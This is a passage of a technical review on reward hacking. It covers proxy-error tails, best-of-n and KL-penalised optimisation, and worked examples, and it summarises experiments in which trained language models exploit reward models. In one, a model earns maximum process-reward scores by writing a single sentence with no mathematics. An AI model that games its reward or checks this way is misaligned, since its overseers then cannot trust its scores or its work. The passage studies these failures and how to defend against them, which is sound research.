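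Newer measurements also point to light tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that for various prompts and models, the upper tail of the reward scores closely follows a normal curve, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

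To test the effect of heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on reward scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, with the original sign kept. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true value. With a KL penalty, the stand-in score rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the proxy generally kept rising. The transformation did not change the ranking of any two answers, so best-of-n would have chosen the same ones as before. The tail of the raw scores matters for training, which averages them, but selection depends on how value and error are distributed on the true value's own scale.

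They then trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model by searching for token sequences with abnormally high scores. This time the KL-penalised runs produced heavier-than-normal tails without any artificial transformation, and an independent reward model's score rose and then declined. Evidently, a reward model can have light tails on ordinary text and heavier tails on text found by optimisation. The 2024 samples of ordinary and random text could not show how heavy the tails are on optimised text, and the search that accompanied them was limited.

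Tails are also hard to measure. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied automatic toxicity ratings instead of reward models and estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. Adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Several language models also seemed to have very heavy tails, but the tails were light after Zhou converted the ratings from probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, to an unbounded scale. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes more than 30,000 prompts per model, about as many as the larger of the 2024 samples.

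### Other optima and bounded rewards

Even with heavy-tailed errors, training won't necessarily produce one of the useless models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring models. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow during training, which could let the true value grow too.

Kwa and colleagues still expect trouble in two common situations. If the training objective stops rewarding a higher average score beyond some point, a model can reach that point through rare extreme errors, then reduce its KL penalty by behaving like the original the rest of the time. If developers instead cap the KL divergence, the model has to use a limited amount of divergence efficiently. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most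 of the average reward, making them less frequent reduces that reward far more than lowering quality does, so quality falls. They consider this argument plausible but don't prove that training would behave this way.

A bounded reward avoids the problem because an error confined to a fixed range cannot have a heavy tail. The error in a pass/fail test is never larger than 1, so heavy-tailed error cannot explain a loss from optimising against such a test. Bounding a reward has a drawback when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its profits and losses were clipped to a fixed interval. In Atari games, however, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

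Developers could also replace the KL divergence with a measure that penalizes rare, extreme changes more. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence. Its order-2 version is log(1 + D), where D is the chi-squared divergence from the previous section. The two changes in the x⁻³ example have Rényi divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme one now gets the larger penalty. A small divergence can no longer produce a large shift in the mean, because the mean cannot move by more than the standard deviation times √D. For this error, adding 15 to the mean requires at least 5.7 nats. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy tails, the stand-in for the true value typically rose and then levelled off under a Rényi penalty.

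### When the error depends on the value

Kwa and colleagues agree with their critics that real reward models seem to violate independence, but point out that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption fail. In a footnote, they consider an error that is unbiased and light-tailed at every true value V. V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. If the same error applied to all options, V would grow without limit as selection got stronger. When the best options have no error, selection instead favors mediocre options with large errors.

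The resulting limit of E[V | U ≥ t] is 1, not zero as the footnote states. Among options with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass, and with a normal error they make up nearly all of those that pass at high thresholds. The gain is therefore capped, but a small change to the example removes it. If the spread of the error is greatest at V = 0 and shrinks smoothly on either side, the passing options concentrate around zero. Light tails alone do not guarantee any lasting gain.

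Light-tailed errors can even lead to a loss. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, so a few attempts help. But the top wrong score grows faster with the number of attempts. With about 27 answers of each kind, the two top scores are equal on average. With many more, a wrong answer usually scores highest, and the chance of selecting a correct one falls towards zero, which is worse than picking at random.

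El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited. In their example, the true value is never positive, and very low values are exponentially rare. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail becomes slightly heavier as the true value gets worse. As the threshold rises, this small difference eventually determines which options pass, and their average true value falls to minus infinity.

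## Theory: errors concentrated on bad options push results below the baseline

A proxy can leave people worse off than a random pick would if its largest errors fall on harmful options. This doesn't require unlimited scores or a low correlation, as an example with only three kinds of option shows.

### A well-correlated proxy that does harm

Suppose a language model writes answers to a customer's question and a scoring model rates them. Half of the answers are useful and nearly all the rest are useless. One in a thousand is harmful but sounds so confident that it gets the highest score.

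| Kind of answer | Share | True value (V) | Proxy score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | 0.1% | −10 | 3 |

The baseline, a random pick, is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.49 on average. The average score is 0.503 and the average of U × V is 0.47, so the covariance is 0.47 − 0.503 × 0.49, or about 0.224. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations, 0.506 and 0.600, gives a correlation of about 0.74, far above the 0.1 in the earlier bell-curve example, where harder selection always helped.

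Best-of-n picks a harmful answer whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It picks a useless answer only if all n are useless, which has probability 0.499ⁿ. Otherwise it picks a useful one. The average true value is therefore

11 × 0.999ⁿ − 10 − 0.499ⁿ

| Answers in the pool | Chance of picking a harmful one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
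| 4 | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.92 |
| 48 | 4.7% | 0.484 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.96 |

Selection helps at first because it quickly removes the useless answers. After six answers there is almost nothing left to gain, but the chance of a harmful pick keeps rising. A useful answer is worth 0.51 more than a random pick, and a harmful one is worth 11 less than a useful one. Selection therefore does worse than a random pick once more than about 4.6% of its picks are harmful, which happens at 48 answers.

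The correlation of 0.74 comes from the difference between useless and useful answers. Among answers that score at least 1, the correlation is −1, and best-of-n almost always picks one of these when the pool is large. An ordinary check on a random sample of 300 answers could easily miss this, because the sample has a 74% chance of containing no harmful answers, and the measured correlation would then be exactly 1.

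Best-of-n can fall below the baseline even when the scoring model does not favour harmful answers on average, a point *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves as an exercise. If we replace 0.1% of the answers, all of them useless, with a second harmful kind that is also worth −10 but scores −23, harmful answers score −10 on average, which equals their worth. The correlation rises slightly to 0.76. But best-of-n never picks the new answers because they score so low, so best-of-100 still averages about −0.05.

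KL-penalised training does worse than best-of-n on the original three kinds of answer. Under the exponential reweighting described earlier, the average true value peaks at only 0.62 and falls below 0.49 when λ reaches about 1.5. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as common. Exponential reweighting multiplies the ratio of useful to useless answers by e^λ, but it also multiplies the ratio of harmful to useful answers by e^(2λ).

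### Leaving out things that compete for resources

A proxy can have large errors on harmful options because it omits things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a proxy that measures only some of these things. If the omitted things compete with the measured ones for limited resources, an optimiser can raise its score by depleting the omitted ones. The proxy's error is then largest for the options that deplete them most.

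Their example is a content feed whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, which is worth 18, and none of the numbers can fall below zero. Optimisation may help at first, since 5, 5, 5 and 5 is worth 20, the highest possible value. But the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which is worth 14.1. A feed that started below 14.1 would still end up better than it began.

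The floor at zero limits the damage in this case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can otherwise be as large as one likes, under these assumptions:

- True value and resource use both change continuously and increase with every attribute.
- The proxy increases with every attribute it measures and ignores at least one.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow, by any route.
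- For every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.

Then, for any u, the true value ends up no higher than u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded, so one of those states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the optimiser can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured one, which raises the score. The feasible states with the highest scores must therefore be worth less than u.

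Diminishing returns satisfy the last assumption if value and resource use are both sums over attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks to zero. The theorem describes optimisation carried to its end, so it doesn't establish when the loss begins, and someone who stops early may end up well above the baseline.

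Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy values the measured attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resource. Small steps then improve the true value, as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

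### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy can omit part of the true reward and still be harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that can never mislead. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

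The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing else has a score and a true value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the score but halves the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when policies can randomise freely, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where the reward depends only on the current state and action. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally, unless the true reward itself rates all policies equally. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. But for a finite list of policies that are not all equivalent in behaviour, some imperfect but unhackable proxy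 always exists.

By this standard, almost every proxy fails, including useful ones. The bell-curve proxy with a correlation of 0.1 is hackable, yet selecting on it raises the true value. The definition has no baseline and does not account for which policies an optimiser is likely to find. It also counts policies with a low score and a high true value, such as a dish-washing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

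### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy as the missing baseline. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under that policy, which rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the base policy never visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. The scoring model in the three-type example meets the definition adopted here, with a correlation of 0.74 and a loss of more than 10 under full optimisation.

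Besides the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues studied three realistic settings. In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some of the political cost. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy doses insulin, and the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. In the language-model setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward. All the proxies correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising any of them without a penalty led to a true reward far below the base policy's.

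| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

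These are median true rewards, so higher is better. They show that a large loss is possible with a correlated proxy, but not how common such losses are, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training in the simulations so that hacking would occur without a penalty.

### Limiting which states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues derive the remedy in the fifth column from their lower bound on the true gain, given earlier. The bound guarantees an improvement on the base policy whenever the proxy gain G_U exceeds √((1 − r²) · D), where D is the chi-squared divergence. They therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to that square root, so a weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

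D compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions they choose in a given state, so it can miss large differences in which states they reach. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change in behaviour, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of penalties based only on action probabilities, none can guarantee an improvement in every environment, however the designer scales it. For a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

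The bound requires the designer to know r, and it applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the bound cannot certify any gain. The scores in the table are for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

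### Preparing for the worst possible true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy.

This worst case has an exact formula. In standard units, any such reward equals rU + √(1 − r²) · W, where W has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The designer knows everything except W. The policy's departure from the base policy has a total size of √D, and G_U is the part of it that lies along the proxy. In the worst case, the remaining part, √(D − G_U²), points directly against W. The guaranteed gain is then

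G_V ≥ r · G_U − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G_U²)

Some reward consistent with r produces exactly this result, so nobody can prove a larger gain from r, G_U and D alone. Both bounds are positive in the same cases, but the newer one guarantees larger gains. In the three-type example, best-of-4 has an average true value of 0.89. The older bound guarantees 0.72 and the newer one 0.86. At best-of-48, both give 0.484, which is also the actual average.

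Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same settings. They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic.

- In traffic and the pandemic, the general version had the best worst-case score. When they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, it also had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range. The version with known features did best at some correlations, but it lost ground when the true reward included features that were absent from training.
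- In the glucose simulator, they tested only the general version because the reward has a single feature. It again had a better worst-case score than the earlier method.
- In the language-model setting, the general version also beat an ensemble, a proxy that combines several reward models. The ensemble improved only a little on the base policy's true reward.

The method trains for the worst-case score, so a better one is not surprising. Liu and colleagues describe their policies only as competitive with the earlier ones on the true reward.

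They also excluded from the scores any run that reached states or actions the base policy never produced, and reported separately how often this happened. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, so the worst case has no limit. The penalty should keep policies away from these states and actions, but both methods estimate it with a neural network trained to distinguish a policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, and that training it longer made such visits much rarer. In the pandemic and glucose settings the network detected none, though they acknowledge that it may have missed them.

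The correlation itself is harder to obtain. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the language model. These are settings of the algorithm and do not measure how well each proxy tracks the true reward.

A designer who estimates r from data can also get it badly wrong. In the three-type example, someone whose sample happened to contain no harmful answers would estimate r = 1. Both formulas would then predict that the true value rises in step with the proxy, no matter how strong the selection is. The only warning would be the appearance of harmful answers.

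## Experiments that optimise learned reward models ever harder

Only experiments can show which errors real reward models make, though theory can describe what such errors might do. Researchers usually increase the optimisation strength in steps and compare the proxy score with the true value at each step. Asking people for the true value every time would cost too much, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large, 6-billion-parameter reward model.

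This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then optimised a language model against each one. They shifted all scores so that the language model averaged zero before optimisation. A negative gold score would therefore mean that the language model had become worse than it was at the start.

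Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

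### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gold score. These curves fit the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

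The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to its starting level where the bracketed term in the formula is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at the return to the start | α/β | e^(α/β) |
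| KL at the return, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

For best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching four times the KL takes far more than four times as many answers. A gold score that peaks at 10 answers returns to its starting value at about 740, and one that peaks at 100 returns to it at about 5 million.

Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and then fall, but do not claim that any run ended below its starting score. They write that the β term implies an unlimited loss eventually, but this extrapolates the fitted curves. The measured results are therefore evidence that further optimisation lost some of the earlier gain, but not that it caused a net loss.

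### Better reward models move the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed with reward model size, so the peak moved quickly to higher KL as size increased. Under the formula, if β falls enough to raise α/β from 2 to 3, the peak occurs at 7.4 times the KL and is about 1.8 times as high. The size of the language model mattered much less. The gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters rose less than that of one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL.

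More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. These models were the weakest signals in the data experiments, and Gao and colleagues report little improvement from optimising against them, rather than harm. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues also left out two very small reward models that were near chance and did not follow the size trend, so the fitted curves do not cover signals that weak.

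Size is a less reliable guide when reward models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But on the "hedge stripping" exploit, a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 21% of pairs, far below chance. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who varied size while keeping the data and design fixed.

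### Why the score falls despite light tails

If the errors were normally distributed and independent of the true value, the gold score would never fall. Heavy-tailed errors could explain a fall, but the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. The researchers suggest that error and true value depend on each other, because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike.

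Answer length is a plausible example, and Gao and colleagues use it too. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers so long that further length makes them worse, while the proxy score keeps rising. Among those answers, the proxy's error grows as the true value falls.

Kwa and colleagues also mention two rival explanations. A stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or the models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavier-tailed errors. Best-of-n could help to settle this. If the error is independent of the true value, even a heavy tail can at worst return the average true value to its starting level. A gold score clearly below that level would therefore show that error and value are dependent.

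### Rewarding each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. This gives a language model something to learn from even when all its answers are wrong. But the step scores come from a learned model, and training can exploit its errors.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The model rewarded by a program that checked final answers solved 71.11% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model rewarded by the product of the step scores solved 31.16%. These models were trained separately, although Gupta and Joshi list the result as a fall from the first score to the second. *VeriGate* does not give the model's score before this training.

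A real loss is still likely. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the model only on problems so hard that the answer checker had almost nothing to reward. Those runs can't have taught the model much, yet it solved 49% of GSM8K after one and 61% after another. So the untrained model could probably solve well over 31%.

Other results in the same paper are much more favourable to step scores:

- With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two rewards gave almost the same result on GSM8K, 92.33% and 92.00%.
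- When the small model used step scores only for problems on which all eight of its attempts had failed, it solved 71.00%.
- When it trained only on hard competition problems, step scores did better than the answer checker, with 64.52% against 49.43%.

The step scores were a bad replacement for a working answer checker and a useful substitute for one that had nothing to reward.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained the same small model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With one process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so style accounted for much of the gain.

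The other process reward model had resisted a direct search for text that would inflate its scores, but the model trained against it still learned to exploit it. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model wrote only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward was the score of the solution's worst step, and a sentence with no mathematics contains no mistakes to lower that score. The drop in accuracy was tiny in percentage points because the starting model could solve almost none of these problems.

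Other experiments found larger losses. In the unpenalised run by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier, the language model ended far below its base policy. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judging models with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a language model below its starting point, while those with 92% or more improved it. An accuracy of 81% is far better than chance, so a signal can do harm without being weak.

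### Choosing among many answers with an imperfect scorer

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier. *T1* (2025) drops that assumption in a simple case where a model answers correctly half the time and a scorer classifies both correct and wrong answers better than chance. The paper proves that a correct pick becomes more likely when the scorer accepts fewer wrong answers.

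Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, erring independently each time. Using it to choose between two answers gives a correct one 55% of the time, and choosing from a larger pool can raise this to at most 60%. If the scorer accepted 90% of correct answers and still accepted 40% of wrong ones, the limit would be 69%. If it still accepted 60% of correct answers but only 10% of wrong ones, the limit would be 86%. Extra attempts can make up for correct answers that the scorer rejects, but not for wrong ones that it accepts.

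Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit is lower for weaker models, because more of their programs that pass the tests are wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the models they tested could not match a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be less readable, for example because they ignored naming conventions.

The best number of attempts in their experiments was often low, but whether resampling does harm depends on the baseline. On average, it can't do worse than submitting the first program unchecked, because the tests they used never reject a correct program, so on every task a passing program is at least as likely to be correct as an unfiltered one. It can do worse than testing one program and giving up if it fails. If a model never solves a certain task but 5% of its programs wrongly pass, the tests will accept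 a wrong program 5% of the time with one attempt and 99.4% of the time with up to a hundred.

Another option is to select less aggressively. Gao and colleagues cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal of a "quantilizer", which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest scorer. In the earlier example with useless, useful and harmful answers, best-of-n was worth at most 0.92 on average, while a random pick from the top half of a large pool is worth 0.98. Picking from the top half at most doubles any answer's chance of being chosen, so the harmful share rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. But the right fraction depends on the true values. In this example, a random pick from the top 1% would be worth −0.1 on average.

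### What early stopping needs to know

The obvious response to these results is to stop optimising before the true value falls. The proxy score usually keeps rising after the true value has peaked, so finding the stopping point requires measuring the true value of some optimised outputs.

If the best-of-n formula holds, two accurate measurements are enough to find the peak, because R/d = α − βd is a straight line when plotted against d. Suppose the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1 (about 6 answers) and 1.2 at d = 2 (about 147 answers). Then α is 1, β is 0.2 and the peak is at about 1,400 answers. If the second measurement were 1.3 instead, the estimated peak would be at about 60,000. But the curve is flat near the peak, so a developer who used 60,000 answers when 1,400 was best would still get a gold score of 1.16 instead of 1.25.

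Early stopping is riskier when the curve is less smooth. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on how the verifier behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Measurements with few attempts cannot predict that accuracy.

The sample therefore has to come from the outputs that optimisation selects. In the three-type example, 300 ordinary answers would probably include no harmful ones, while 300 answers selected by best-of-48 contain about 14 on average. A sample of 300 is large enough to detect a 40-point collapse in the success rate, but not a decline of two or three points, because the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points.

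Cheaper guides only partly replace such measurements:

- **KL divergence.** The peak came at almost the same KL for both sizes of language model that Gao and colleagues tested, so a developer might reuse a known limit with the same reward model and method. A KL penalty is no way round the problem. In their experiments it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.
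- **A second reward model.** Agrawal and colleagues compared a model trained on step scores with one that used them only when all attempts had failed. The first averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but only 0.03 on an independent one, and the second averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The independent scorer exposed the exploitation. But both models were correct less than 2% of the time, so its higher score for the second model did not mean more correct answers.
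- **The rarity of errors.** The guarantee by Shang and colleagues that rare errors do little damage is useful only for short training. In their simplified setting, each extra unit of training time can require the errors to be about 22,000 times rarer at the start.

Developers can also collect new labels during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case by dividing the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

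R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far from the start and k times as high. This result assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can hold only for a limited number of rounds. Each round also needs a new set of true-value labels.

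## Experiments that add random errors to automatic checkers

The errors of a learned reward model are hard to control, so it is difficult to tell which of them made a trained model worse. With an automatic checker, researchers can set the error rate themselves. They start with a checker that is nearly always right, such as a good test suite, and reverse a chosen share of its verdicts at random. They can then compare a model trained on the altered verdicts with the untrained model and with one trained on the original verdicts.

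### How random errors change training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what such errors should do. They consider a single question that the model answers wrongly with probability p. In terms of the checker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), Youden's J is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that is no better than a coin toss, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

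Training divides the difference between each output's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. With errors, the average reward is q = 1 − FNR − Jp, and the standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). A correct output earns J more than a wrong one on average, so after the division it is ahead by J/σ. This lead changes the model fastest when correct and wrong outputs are both common, and p therefore changes at the rate

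dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever the model produces both kinds of output, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic direction and only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it could do.

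This is the covariance rule for a yes-or-no signal. In general, the covariance can change sign as training shifts the outputs, but J does not depend on p, so training cannot turn from helpful to harmful as long as the two error rates stay fixed.

### A checker with J = 0.1

Suppose a checker accepts 55% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones. If half of the model's outputs are correct, the correlation between the checker's verdicts and correctness is only 0.1. In a group of four correct and four wrong outputs, the wrong ones receive more passes than the correct ones 26% of the time, and the group pushes the model in the wrong direction. The correct ones receive more passes 48% of the time, and the remaining groups are ties. Averaged over many groups, the push is in the right direction.

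This is true even for a model that is almost always wrong. If 1% of the model's outputs are correct, 1.2% of the outputs that the checker accepts are correct. Training therefore still makes correct outputs slightly more common, even though nearly 99% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

According to the equation, raising the share of correct outputs from 50% to 90% takes about 12 times as long with the error-prone checker as with a perfect one, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 27 times as long.

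### The test on Python programs

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty. They made two passes over the problems and randomly reversed some of the checker's verdicts, independently for each program. The results below are for 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

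| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row where J is not zero, but the size does not match as well. Scaled from the row with 70% false positives, the equation predicts a loss of roughly half a point at J = −0.1, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have contributed. A deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the limit and automatically receive no reward, which adds false negatives and pushes J down further.

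The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. The equation offers an explanation. When 87% of programs are wrong, a checker that accepts no wrong programs passes few programs, so σ is small and each pass counts for more. If all the problems were equally hard, learning would start about 2.3 times as fast as with the checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs. The real advantage should be smaller, because about 73% of groups of eight would contain no accepted program and teach the model nothing. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their result about the last stage of training, but that result favours the opposite checker, since it implies that learning is fastest when there are no false negatives.

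By the same equation, the advantage reverses once more than half of the outputs are correct. The finding may therefore apply mainly to tasks the model usually fails. It also comes from just one pair of settings with one model.

### Large error rates with little loss

Two other studies found that models can tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without errors. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4.

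In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, the checker either judged all 16 programs in a group correctly or reversed all their test results. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a penalty for answers that contain no code block. The untrained model scored 0.487.

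| Groups reversed | J | Score late in training | Difference from no errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
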